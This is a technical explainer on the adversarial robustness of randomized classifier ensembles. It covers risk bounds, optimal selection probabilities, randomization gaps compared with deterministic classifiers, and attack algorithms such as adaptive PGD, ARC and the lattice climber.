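Vorobeychik and Li also modelled what the attacker does after learning the classifier. If the attacker crafts a single input to get past one of the two classifiers, choosing between them with equal probability is always the best defence, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two accurate classifiers cannot disagree often, because their disagreement rate Δ is at most e₁ + e₂. With error rates of 2% each, the attack would succeed at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li assume that an input made for one classifier also fools the other with probability 1 − Δ, which ties transferability to agreement on ordinary inputs.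 Dbouk and Shanbhag need no such assumption, because q₁ counts the inputs where no shared perturbation exists. For attacks that affect a broad range of inputs indiscriminately, Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier.

### Three members

With three members the best probabilities can be unequal even when all of them are positive. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that at least one of the following ten choices always achieves the lowest possible risk:

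| How the system draws | Selection probabilities |
|---|---|
| One member alone | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
| Two members equally | (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½) |
| One member half of the time, the other two a quarter each | (½, ¼, ¼), (¼, ½, ¼), (¼, ¼, ½) |
| All three equally | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |

The proof depends on where the graph of the risk can bend. Suppose p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃. This order determines nearly every maximum in the formula. For example, an attacker who can fool either member 1 or member 2 will choose member 1. The exception is the choice between fooling member 1 and fooling members 2 and 3 together, which depends on whether p₁ is greater than p₂ + p₃. The line p₁ = p₂ + p₃ divides the set of probabilities with that order into two triangles. The risk is linear on each triangle, so its lowest value there is at a corner. The corners are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, ¼, ¼) and (⅓,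 ⅓, ⅓), and the other five orders give the rest of the table. All ten entries are needed, because for each one there are data on which it gives a lower risk than the other nine.

The choice (½, ¼, ¼) is the best one in the following case. On half of the inputs, one perturbation fools members 2 and 3 together and another fools member 1, but none fools member 1 along with either of the others. On the remaining inputs, member 1 is robust, and the attacker can fool member 2 or member 3 but not both. The risk is

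R = ½ · max(p₁, p₂ + p₃) + ½ · max(p₂, p₃)

Used alone, member 1 has a risk of 0.5 and each of the others has a risk of 1. Pairing member 1 with only one of the others doesn't lower the risk below 0.5, and neither does drawing equally from all three. But drawing member 1 half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time cuts the risk by a quarter, to 0.375. On the first half of the inputs, the attacker has to choose between two options that each succeed half of the time. On the second half, no perturbation succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

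A developer with two or three classifiers therefore needs to test only a few mixtures. With two, the developer needs to attack only each classifier alone and the mixture that chooses between them with equal probability.

### Limits for any number of members

For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag give limits that depend only on the members' own risks. With the members in order from the most robust to the least, so that R₁ ≤ … ≤ R_M,

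min over k of R_k/k ≤ R(p) ≤ R_M

The upper limit follows from the comparison with the average member, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. A randomized ensemble is therefore never less robust than its worst member. If all members are equally robust, random selection lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged.

An equal draw among any k members has a risk of at least R_k/k. At least one of those members has a risk of R_k or more, because only k − 1 members come before the k-th in the order. The attacker can fool that member on at least a fraction R_k of the inputs. The draw picks that member with probability 1/k, so the attacker can cause an error on each of those inputs with probability at least 1/k.

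The same limit applies to unequal probabilities, because any set of probabilities is a combination of equal draws. For example, drawing three members with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is the same as using the first member 20% of the time, drawing equally from the first two 20% of the time, and drawing equally from all three 60% of the time. If an attacker always targets the vulnerable member most likely to be drawn, the attack has a 1/k chance of success in each equal draw among k members that include a vulnerable one. The risk is therefore at least a weighted average of the values R_k/k, and so at least the smallest of them.

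Suppose the members have risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The candidates for the lower limit are 0.4/1 = 0.4, 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 0.9/3 = 0.3, so no mixture can have a risk below 0.25 or above 0.9. A mixture can reach 0.25 only if the attacker can never fool the first two members with the same input and the second is vulnerable wherever the first is. The system would then draw equally from these two and never use the third.

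For any list of member risks, Dbouk and Shanbhag construct an ensemble that reaches the lower limit, so nobody can improve the limit without knowing more about the members. In their construction, each member is vulnerable to one perturbation that fools no other member, and a more robust member fails only on inputs where every less robust member also fails.

They also derive a rule of thumb for training members one after another. After m members, the next should have a risk of at most (1 + 1/m) times the last one's. With the first two members above, a third would need a risk of at most 0.75. The rule is strict for the second member, where it gives the same factor of two as before, but it is only a guide for later members, since few ensembles come near the limit. When only the first member has any robustness and the others have a risk of 1, the lower limit is the smaller of R₁ and 1/M. A first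 member with a risk of 0.4 would then need at least two such partners before a mixture could beat it, and one with a risk of 0.1 would need at least ten.

Real ensembles fall far short of the limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five copies of a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained each copy adversarially and separately, from different random starting weights. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each copy had an error rate of about 58%, so the lower limit would be about 11.6%. Choosing a copy at random with equal probability gave an error rate of 54.2%, less than 4 percentage points below the copies' average.

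Ordinary mistakes account for some of the shortfall. The copies misclassified about 26% of unaltered images on average. Because an attacker can leave an image unaltered, choosing among the copies with equal probability could not have lowered the risk below about 26%. The theoretical limit doesn't include this constraint because it depends only on the members' adversarial risks.

### Searching for the best probabilities

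For more than three members, the list of candidate probabilities soon becomes too long to check. Dbouk and Shanbhag instead search step by step with the subgradient method, a standard way to minimize a convex function whose graph has corners. Their algorithm usually starts from equal probabilities and repeats four steps:

1. Attack the current mixture at every training input, and record which members each perturbation fools.
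2. For each member i, compute gᵢ, the share of inputs on which the perturbation fooled it.
3. Subtract a small multiple of gᵢ from each pᵢ. The multiple is a/t in round t, where a is a constant, so the steps shrink over time.
4. Replace the result with the nearest list of probabilities that are not negative and sum to 1.

At the end, the algorithm returns the probabilities with the lowest measured risk in any round.

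Suppose the search starts from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier case, where two members each have a risk of 0.5 and q₁ = 0.2. At the q₁ inputs the attacker targets member 1, so g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = 0.3, and the risk is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. With a = 0.5, the third step gives 0.55 and 0.05, and the fourth adds 0.2 to each, making the new probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The risk is now 0.45, and further rounds move the probabilities towards 0.5 each.

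The method works because the gᵢ give a lower bound on the risk of every other mixture. If the defender changes the probabilities to p′ and the attacker keeps the old perturbations, the error rate is g₁p′₁ + … + g_M p′_M, and an attacker who adapts can do at least as well. This bound equals the true risk at the current p, so a change to the probabilities that raises the bound cannot lower the risk. The algorithm therefore moves the probabilities in a direction that lowers the bound.

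This argument requires an attack that finds the worst perturbation at every input, which no practical attack can promise for neural networks. Even with a perfect attack, the guarantee on speed is weak. After T rounds, the excess over the lowest possible risk on the training data is at most

( ‖p⁽¹⁾ − p*‖² + M a² Σ 1/t² ) / ( 2a Σ 1/t )

where p⁽¹⁾ is the starting point, p* is a best choice, the bars denote the ℓ2 norm and both sums run from t = 1 to T. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so the excess does shrink to zero, but the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. For five members that start with equal probabilities, if the best choice is a single member, the formula allows an excess of 0.85 after 10 rounds and 0.18 after a million, even with the most favourable constant a. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran 10 rounds at a time during training, so the case for the algorithm in practice rests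 on its measured results.

In one test, the algorithm helped mainly by dropping a member. The ensemble consisted of five networks trained for averaging with the MRBoost method. The fifth network had a robust accuracy of only 33.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.2% for the first. The algorithm gave the first four networks a probability of 0.25 each and the fifth a probability of 0, which raised the robust accuracy of the random draw from 48.05% to 48.91%.

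### Why averaged scores lack the upper limit

The upper limit R_M does not hold for ensembles that average scores. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove this with the earlier example of two linear classifiers that each fail on a different one of two inputs, while their average fails on both. If the first input makes up a share q of the data, the members have risks of 1 − q and q, and the averaging ensemble has a risk of 1.

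Adding members can widen the gap between choosing one at random and averaging their scores. Suppose there are ten members, two labels and ten equally common inputs, and each member is wrong on a different input. A member's score for the right label is −10 where it is wrong and +1 elsewhere, so the scores at every input add up to −10 + 9 = −1. If the attacker's budget is too small to change the sign of any member's score or of the average, each member has a risk of 10%, and so does choosing one at random, but the averaging ensemble is always wrong.

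When the ensemble picks one member at random, a member that misclassifies an input adds only its chance of being picked, here 10%, to the probability of error on that input, however confident it is.

Dbouk and Shanbhag caution that the missing guarantee does not make averaging ensembles inherently more vulnerable, since one unfavourable arrangement of scores is enough for the proof. The lack of a guarantee also does not extend to every rule that runs all the members. For example, with the same ten members, a majority vote is right on every input, while an equal random draw is wrong 10% of the time.

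## Can a deterministic classifier do as well as a randomized one?

Choosing a member at random can be more robust than using any one member alone. But a developer could instead combine the same members by a fixed rule, or use a different deterministic classifier. Whether randomization still has an advantage then depends on the attacker. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one that does better. Later authors, assuming a different attacker, proved that with two classes, some deterministic classifier achieves the lowest possible adversarial risk.

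### The argument from game theory

Pinot and colleagues treat two-class classification under attack as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses where to move each input within the budget. A pure Nash equilibrium is a fixed classifier and a fixed attack such that neither player gains by changing only their own choice. If the game has one, no randomized classifier can beat the defender's choice, because every other classifier does at least as badly against the equilibrium attack.

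In Pinot and colleagues' main setting, the attacker's score is the error rate minus λ times the share of inputs moved, where λ is a penalty between 0 and 1. In a second version, the penalty grows with the distance moved. They prove that if both classes can occur anywhere in the input space, neither version has a pure Nash equilibrium.

With a penalty for each input moved, the attacker moves only the inputs that the classifier gets right and that are close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. Afterward, the classifier is wrong about every input in a strip along each side of the boundary, because the inputs that stayed there were already misclassified and the ones that crossed over now are too. The defender would therefore do better to swap the labels in both strips. But the old attack is no longer the best one against the new classifier, so the players never reach an equilibrium.

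The swapped classifier is also useful in combination with the original. Pinot and colleagues prove that the attacker's best score falls if the system draws the original with a probability α larger than both λ and 1 − λ, and the swapped classifier otherwise.

Suppose each input is a single number. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 and −1, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.5. The original classifier puts its boundary at 0. Its partner gives the opposite label between −0.5 and 0.5 and agrees with it elsewhere. With λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8, the attacker's best scores are:

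| Attacker | Original classifier alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.3 per input moved | 0.264 | 0.215 |
| Pays nothing | 0.309 | 0.317 |

If the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.3 for moving an input, moving one across the boundary at 0 gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 against the original classifier, but only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 against the mixture. There are other inputs where only the partner can be fooled, but this attacker ignores them because fooling the partner alone adds 0.2 to the chance of error, which is less than the penalty. An attacker with no penalty attacks those inputs too, and against that attacker the mixture does slightly worse than the original classifier.

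In this example, no randomized classifier can beat the original one against an attacker who faces no penalty for changing inputs. That attacker can move every input 0.5 towards the boundary, even when the move is pointless. The classes are then centred at +0.5 and −0.5, and 0 is still the best place for the boundary, so the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues show such a case themselves, but they call the equilibrium trivial and argue that a real attacker would not be indifferent to pointless changes.

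That is a reasonable view of attackers, but the usual definition of adversarial risk has no penalty. When λ is 0, α would have to be larger than 1, so the theorem about mixtures does not cover this case.

### With two classes, some vote does at least as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues set these results against work by Pydi and Jog and by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, who studied adversarial risk without a penalty and allowed practically any decision rule. For two classes, both groups proved that some deterministic classifier achieves the lowest possible risk. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues then show how to find a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust as a given randomized one. The argument has five steps:

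1. Call the labels 0 and 1, and let g(x) be the total weight of the members that output 1 at x. For any threshold t from 0 to 1, let h_t be the deterministic classifier that outputs 1 if g(x) > t and 0 otherwise.
2. If the true label is 0, the attacker wants g to be as high as possible. Let G be its highest value within the budget. The randomized ensemble then errs with probability G. The attacker can fool h_t exactly when t is below G, which is true of a fraction G of all thresholds.
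3. If the true label is 1, the attacker wants g to be as low as possible. If its lowest value is L, the randomized ensemble errs with probability 1 − L, and the attacker can fool a fraction 1 − L of the threshold classifiers.
4. At every input, the randomized ensemble's probability of error therefore equals the share of threshold classifiers that the attacker can fool. Averaging over the data gives R(p) = ∫ R(h_t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.
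5. An average cannot be lower than all of the values that go into it, so at least one threshold classifier has a risk no higher than R(p).

The threshold classifiers apply different cut-offs to the same score, so their matching penny gap is zero and choosing among them at random has no benefit.

An ensemble of M equally weighted members has only M different threshold classifiers. The kth outputs label 1 if at least k members do. With unequal weights, each threshold classifier is a weighted vote, and there can be up to 2^M − 1 of them.

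The best k need not be a majority. In an earlier example, one perturbation could fool three of five equally weighted members on two thirds of the inputs and none on the rest. A random draw had a risk of 40% and a majority vote had a risk of 67%. Suppose that half of the vulnerable inputs have label 0 and half have label 1. If label 1 needs only two votes, the attacker still succeeds on the vulnerable inputs with label 0 but fails on those with label 1, because two members still vote correctly. This reduces the risk to 33%. The rules for k = 1 to 5 have risks of 33%, 33%, 67%, 33% and 33%, which average 40%, as the theorem requires.

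The majority vote has a weaker guarantee. With five equal members, it can fail only at inputs where μmax is at least 0.6. If the average of μmax is R, such inputs make up at most R/0.6 of the data, so the vote's risk is at most 1.67 times that of the random draw. This factor approaches 2 as the ensemble grows. The guarantee holds for any number of classes.

The argument also explains the earlier example in which a mixture of two linear classifiers had a risk of 1/4, although no single linear classifier could do better than 1/3. At each of the three points with label 0, the attacker could fool at least one of the two classifiers but never both at once. A rule that outputs 1 only if both classifiers do therefore has a risk of zero. A rule that outputs 1 if either does has a risk of 1/2. The average of these two risks is 1/4, which is the mixture's risk.

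The better rule outputs 1 inside a wedge between two lines, which no single linear classifier can do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that random selection cannot help if the set of allowed classifiers already contains such combinations, meaning that for any two classifiers in the set, it also contains the one that outputs 1 where both do and the one that outputs 1 where either does. The set of all decision rules meets this condition, but the set of linear classifiers does not, and the set of networks of one fixed size generally does not. If a developer is limited to a set that does not meet the condition, a mixture can be more robust than every deterministic classifier in that set.

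A deterministic classifier built from the members usually has to run all of them to count the votes, while random selection runs only one. With five equally large members, the vote therefore takes up to five times as much computation per prediction. If the system can run only one member per prediction, the deterministic alternative is to use the same member every time, and a mixture can outperform that. The developer also has to find a good threshold for the vote, since the theorem guarantees only that one exists. In practice, this means attacking the vote separately at each candidate threshold.

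The same argument applies to classifiers that add random noise to the input. With two classes, a deterministic classifier can output label 1 whenever that label's probability under the noise exceeds a threshold. For some threshold, this classifier is at least as robust as a single noisy prediction. Randomized smoothing, a defence that returns the most probable label under noise, is the special case with a threshold of 1/2.

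Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, present a general way to derandomize a robust classifier, so that it needs no randomness at prediction time but stays as robust. They tested it on an existing randomized defence called Random Projection Filters, and the deterministic version was more robust against various attacks. They also point out that a deterministic classifier always gives the same label to the same input, which is an advantage when important decisions depend on the label.

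### With three classes, randomization can win

With three or more classes, a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one, even if the defender can use any decision rule. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*) and García Trillos and colleagues independently found an example of this with only three data points.

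Suppose three equally common points, A, B and C, belong to different classes and form an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.8ε. The attacker can move each point by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The discs of radius ε around any two points overlap, because the points are less than 2ε apart. But the three discs have no point in common, since even the centre of the triangle is 1.04ε from each corner.

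An input in the overlap of A's and B's discs could have come from either point. A deterministic classifier gives it one label, so the attacker can cause an error at A or at B. The same is true of the other two pairs, so at most one of the three points can be safe. The risk of any deterministic classifier is therefore at least 2/3, and a classifier that always outputs A's class has a risk of exactly 2/3.

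Now take two classifiers that go around the triangle in opposite directions:

| Where the input lies | Clockwise classifier | Anticlockwise classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of A and B | A | B |
| Overlap of B and C | B | C |
| Overlap of C and A | C | A |

In the rest of each disc, both classifiers give the right label. At A, the attacker can fool the clockwise classifier only in the overlap with C, and the anticlockwise one only in the overlap with B. The same pattern holds at B and C. The attacker can therefore fool either classifier at every point, so each classifier alone has a risk of 1. But no input lies in two overlaps, so no perturbation fools both classifiers, and μmax is 1/2 at every point. Choosing between them with equal probability has a risk of 1/2, although each classifier alone is far worse than the best deterministic classifier.

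No classifier can have a risk below 1/2, because the attacker can move each point into one of its two overlaps, chosen with equal probability. An input in the overlap of A and B is then equally likely to have come from either, so any label is wrong at least half of the time. A deterministic classifier can also achieve 1/2 against this attack, but an attacker who knows its choices can change the attack and raise the risk to at least 2/3.

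The threshold argument fails here because it requires a single number, g(x), that the attacker always wants to push in one direction, and three labels involve several probabilities. The two classifiers' votes are tied in every overlap, and any fixed tie-breaking rule produces a deterministic classifier, whose risk is at least 2/3.

Such a triangle can't occur with only two classes, because at least two of any three points share a label, and a classifier can give that label throughout both of their discs. In a larger ring, where each point's disc overlaps only those of its neighbours, the two labels must alternate, so the number of points is even. A deterministic classifier can therefore protect half of the points by choosing every second one.

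### Set packing

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study which data sets allow a randomized classifier to win. They consider a finite number of data points, where point i has probability wᵢ. A set of points is in conflict if all of them belong to different classes and some input is within the budget of every one. Let qᵢ be the probability that the classifier gives the right label to point i under the worst perturbation. At an input shared by several conflicting points, the probabilities of their labels add up to at most 1. The lowest possible risk therefore follows from

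1 − R = max Σ wᵢqᵢ, with Σ qᵢ ≤ 1 over every set of points in conflict

For a deterministic classifier, each qᵢ must be 0 or 1, so finding the maximum is a set packing problem: choosing the heaviest collection of points with no two in conflict. For a randomized classifier, each qᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1, so the problem becomes fractional set packing. The difference between the two maxima is the randomization gap, the most that randomization can gain on the data.

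In the triangle, the best whole-number choice protects one point and gives 1/3, while setting every qᵢ to 1/2 gives 1/2, so the randomization gap is 1/6. If the three discs had a point in common, the three probabilities could sum to at most 1. Randomizing would then also give at most 1/3, and there would be no gap.

For a positive gap, the data must contain at least one of three structures:

- A group of points in which every pair is in conflict but the whole group is not, as in the triangle.
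- A ring of five or more points, odd in number, in which each point is in conflict only with its two neighbours. Graph theorists call this an odd hole.
- The reverse pattern, an odd anti-hole, in which each point is in conflict with every point except its two neighbours in the ring. With five points this is again a ring, so the pattern is new only from seven points on.

One example of an odd hole is a ring of five equally common points, each from a different class. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, because any three would include two neighbours, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can set every qᵢ to 1/2, which gives a risk of 1/2.

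Many image experiments use the ℓ∞ norm, under which the budgets are boxes. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point, so the triangle cannot occur under this norm, although odd holes and anti-holes still can.

None of the three structures guarantees a gap, because the gap also depends on the points' probabilities. Dai and colleagues show that the lowest possible risk in the three-point example is 1/2, or 1 minus the largest point probability if that is smaller. If A has probability 0.6, a classifier that always outputs A's class has a risk of 0.4, and randomization cannot improve on it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that whenever the points contain one of the structures, some choice of probabilities produces a gap. A computer can check for the structures efficiently, but deciding whether the gap exceeds a given size is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method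 is known.

The gap can be large. If one point from each of K classes is placed so that every pair is in conflict but no three are jointly in conflict, a deterministic classifier can protect only one point. Its risk is therefore at least 1 − 1/K, while a randomized classifier still achieves 1/2. With ten classes, the risks are 0.9 and 0.5. The gap approaches 1/2 as K grows, and the 2025 work also constructs distributions with gaps close to 1/2 for the ℓ∞ norm.

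These are constructed data sets, and the theorems compare the best classifiers possible in principle. If no two points from different classes are within 2ε of each other, there are no conflicts, and a deterministic classifier can have zero risk on the data. If random selection helps on such data, it is because the classifiers that developers can train fall short of the best possible one.

### Attackers who can try again

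All of these comparisons give the attacker one attempt per input. If the system draws a new member for every prediction, an attacker who may submit N times and needs only one error succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − μmax)^N

If μmax = 0.6, an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99. Changing the perturbation between attempts doesn't help, because no perturbation succeeds with probability greater than μmax.

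An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same input to a deterministic classifier. Suppose μmax is 0.4 at an input to an ensemble of five equally weighted members. A majority vote is right every time, but an attacker who gets five random draws causes at least one error with probability 0.92. In the three-point example, allowing two attempts raises the mixture's risk from 1/2 to 3/4, while the best deterministic classifier's risk stays at 2/3.

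With enough attempts, an attacker will almost certainly succeed on any input where at least one member is vulnerable. The randomized ensemble is then less robust than its worst member, unless that member is vulnerable on every input where any other member is. Adding members can make the ensemble less robust to this attacker, but never more.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attribute this threat model to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas et al., 2023) and reply that they are interested in expected accuracy. That is the right measure for a spam filter if the sender's profit depends on the share of messages that get through. For a face-recognition lock, where one false acceptance opens the door, the chance of at least one error in N attempts is more relevant.

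## How is the perturbation that fools the most members found?

To compute μmax at an input, an evaluator must find the single perturbation that fools the largest total weight of members. If the members are linear, the evaluator can quickly check whether one perturbation fools a given set of them. But the number of sets doubles with every added member, so practical attacks either test only some of the sets or replace the count of fooled members with a smoother quantity that gradient methods can optimize.

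### Why exact search is hard

A linear two-class member outputs label 1 at x′ if

θᵢ·x′ + bᵢ ≥ 0

and label 0 otherwise. Here θᵢ is a list of weights, one per input coordinate, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the true label is 0, the attacker fools the member by satisfying this inequality. With equally weighted members, the best attack therefore satisfies as many of the M inequalities as possible. Without a budget, this is the maximum feasible linear subsystem problem, which is NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP.

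Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use this to prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard too, by turning any list of inequalities into an attack:

1. Each inequality becomes a member that outputs 1 wherever the inequality holds.
2. The input is the origin, and its true label is 0.
3. All members have equal weight.
4. The budget is large enough to reach every region into which the members' boundaries divide the space.

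The share of members a perturbation fools is then the share of inequalities it satisfies, so a fast method for finding the best attack would also solve the inequality problem quickly.

Perdomo and Singer had earlier proved a weaker result, that finding a perturbation that fools members with a total weight of exactly B is NP-complete. They start from the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to B. Each number becomes the weight of one member, and each member's output depends only on the sign of its own coordinate, so the attacker can fool any subset. Finding μmax is trivial in this construction, though, because making every coordinate positive fools all the members.

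These results concern ensembles of growing size, but exact search is feasible for a few linear members. Perdomo and Singer show that M linear members and k labels divide the input space into at most k^M regions, and that each member's output is constant within a region. The regions are convex, so a standard optimization routine can find the point in each region closest to x. With five members, there are at most 243 regions to check for three labels and 100,000 for ten. The method doesn't work for neural networks because their regions need not be convex.

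### Attacking the average

The usual attack on a single network is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and returns it to the nearest allowed point whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget. Pinot and colleagues' version for randomized ensembles, called adaptive PGD, follows the gradient of the members' average loss, weighted by their selection probabilities.

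Dbouk and Shanbhag analyze it for linear members with scores fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where a positive score means label +1 and a negative one means label −1. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

−y (p₁λ₁w₁ + … + p_Mλ_Mw_M)

where λᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the wrong label. At each step, adaptive PGD therefore attacks one blended linear classifier, which may not resemble any member. The blend also favours the wrong members. λᵢ is above one half for a member that is already fooled and below one half for a member that is still right, so among members with similar weights, the ones that need no more attention pull hardest.

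Dbouk and Shanbhag use two linear members that point in opposite directions to prove that adaptive PGD can miss an easy attack. In one dimension, suppose the input is 0 with label +1, perturbations from −2 to 2 are allowed, and the members' scores are 1 + x and 1 − x. Moving the input below −1 fools the first member, and moving it above 1 fools the second. But if the system draws each member half of the time, the two gradients cancel at 0, so adaptive PGD never moves the input.

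A random starting point would break that tie, but it doesn't help in every case. Take the earlier example of two members with boundaries 0.8 to the right of the input and 0.8 above it, and an ℓ2 budget of 1. Let their scores be 0.8 − x₁ and 0.8 − x₂. Moving right to (1, 0) fools the first member and gives an average loss of 0.58. Moving diagonally to (0.71, 0.71) fools neither member but gives an average loss of 0.65, the highest possible within the budget. An attack that is better at maximizing the average loss is therefore more likely to end at the diagonal point and fool neither member.

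Experiments on neural networks fit this explanation. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked a randomized ensemble of two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Adaptive PGD left a robust accuracy of 61.1%. Adding ten random restarts raised it to 63.0%, even though restarts can only increase the average loss that the attack finds. Their own attack, ARC, reduced robust accuracy to 40.7%.

Another common attack averages the members' scores and then attacks the averaged model. Perdomo and Singer point out that this attack can stop too early, because a minority of confidently wrong members is enough to make the averaged model wrong.

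### The attack as a game

Perdomo and Singer allow the attacker to randomize as well. They treat each input as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses probabilities for the members, the attacker chooses probabilities q for a list of perturbations, and the attacker's payoff is the chance of an error. The attacker wants even the member that errs least to err often:

max over q of min over i of P(a perturbation drawn from q fools member i)

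In the five-member example without its robust member 5, one perturbation fools members 1, 2 and 3, and another fools members 3 and 4. Each perturbation leaves at least one member correct, so a defender who expected it could use that member. But an attacker who picks between the two with equal probability fools every member at least half of the time. The defender can limit the attacker's success rate to one half by choosing member 1 or member 4 with equal probability, so neither side can do better.

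This defender can choose new probabilities for each input, whereas μmax takes the probabilities as given. Finding μmax is still part of the solution, because the algorithm for the game, called multiplicative weights, needs it in every round:

1. Find the perturbation that fools the most weight under the current probabilities, which are equal in the first round.
2. Lower the probability of every member that it fooled, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

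Finally, the attacker draws at random from the perturbations found in all rounds. If the first step is exact, about 4 ln(M)/δ² rounds bring the result within δ of the best possible. For five members and δ = 0.1, that is 644 rounds. Perdomo and Singer ran 30 in their experiments and found that the attack converged quickly.

For the first step, Perdomo and Singer use the exact search over regions when there are few linear members. Otherwise they run PGD to minimize a weighted sum of reverse hinge losses:

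Σ pᵢ · max(y·fᵢ(x′), 0)

Each member's term in the sum shrinks as the perturbed input approaches that member's decision boundary, and is zero once the member misclassifies the input. A fooled member therefore stops influencing the search unless a later step makes it classify the input correctly again. For linear members the sum is convex, so PGD can get arbitrarily close to the minimum, which is zero if some perturbation fools every member.

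If no perturbation fools every member, minimizing the sum can fail just as adaptive PGD does. In the one-dimensional example with equal probabilities, the sum is 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, where both members are right, and rises to 1.5 at −2 and 2, where one of them is wrong. An attacker who minimizes the sum to fool both members therefore fools neither. The attack also needs a way to decide which members to stop trying to fool.

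### ARC

ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers, deals with the members one at a time. For linear two-class members, it goes through the ensemble once:

1. Order the members from the most to the least likely to be drawn, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next member, compute the distance ζ from x to its boundary and the direction g of the shortest route there.
3. Add a multiple β of g to the current perturbation, and rescale the result to size ε.
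4. Keep the new perturbation if it fools at least as much weight as the old one. Then return to step 2 until no members are left.

The multiple has to be large enough for the new perturbation to fool the member in question, whatever the old one was. If a is how far the old perturbation already goes towards the member's boundary, ARC uses

β = ε · |ζ − a| / (ε − ζ) + 0.05ε

for members with ζ < ε. When the boundary is near the edge of the budget, β is very large, and the new perturbation points almost straight at this member.

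Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all the members classify x correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them, ARC finds a perturbation that does. In that case, some member's decision boundary lies within the budget. When ARC reaches that member, it has either already fooled another or now fools this one, and it never replaces its perturbation with one that fools members of less total weight. The same reasoning shows that the members ARC fools always have at least as much total weight as the heaviest vulnerable member.

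ARC may fool only one member even when another perturbation would fool more. Suppose two equally weighted members have boundaries 0.6 to the right of the input and 0.6 above it, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. ARC first moves to (1, 0), which fools the first member. It then adds a step of size β = 1.55 toward the second member's boundary and rescales the result, (1, 1.55), to length 1. This gives (0.54, 0.84), which fools the second member but no longer fools the first, since 0.54 is less than 0.6. ARC ends with one fooled member, although (0.71, 0.71) would fool both.

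For neural networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation around the current point, takes a limited step and repeats the whole pass, typically 20 or 50 times. The guarantee no longer applies. With more than two labels, ARC also has to estimate which wrong label has the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that checking only the four wrong labels with the highest scores changed the measured robust accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points and cut the running time from 50 minutes to less than 4.

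### The lattice climber attack

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call an attack effective if it fools at least one member whenever that is possible, which is essentially what ARC guarantees for linear members. Their lattice climber attack is designed to reach a maximal set, one to which no other member can be added. It keeps a pool of members that one perturbation fools together:

1. Put the members in some order, and start with an empty pool.
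2. Add the next member to the pool.
3. Run PGD on the sum of the reverse hinge losses of the members in the pool, ignoring all the others.
4. If the sum reaches zero, keep the new member and the new perturbation. Otherwise remove the member and go back to the previous perturbation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every member has had one turn.

This attack solves the problem with the reverse hinge loss because it tries to fool one more member at a time and drops any that it can't add. In the one-dimensional example, it fools the first member, fails to add the second, and still fools the first.

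For linear two-class members, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with suitable PGD settings the final pool is maximal, meaning that no rejected member could be added to it. Suppose some rejected member j could be added. Every member in the pool when j was tested is also in the final pool, so a perturbation that fools the final pool and j would also have fooled the earlier pool and j. An exact search would have found such a perturbation and kept j. The proof therefore depends on PGD finding a shared perturbation whenever one exists.

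The five-member example separates the three standards. With equal weights, an effective attack may fool a single member, for a weight of 0.2. A maximal attack reaches {3, 4} or {1, 2, 3}, so it is sure of 0.4, and only an optimal attack is sure of 0.6. Which maximal set the lattice climber reaches depends on the order of the members:

| Weights of members 1 to 5 | Order | Final pool | Weight fooled | μmax |
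|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | {1, 2, 3} | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 each | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | {3, 4} | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 | {3, 4} | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.22, 0.22, 0.16, 0.3, 0.1 | 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 | {3, 4} | 0.46 | 0.6 |

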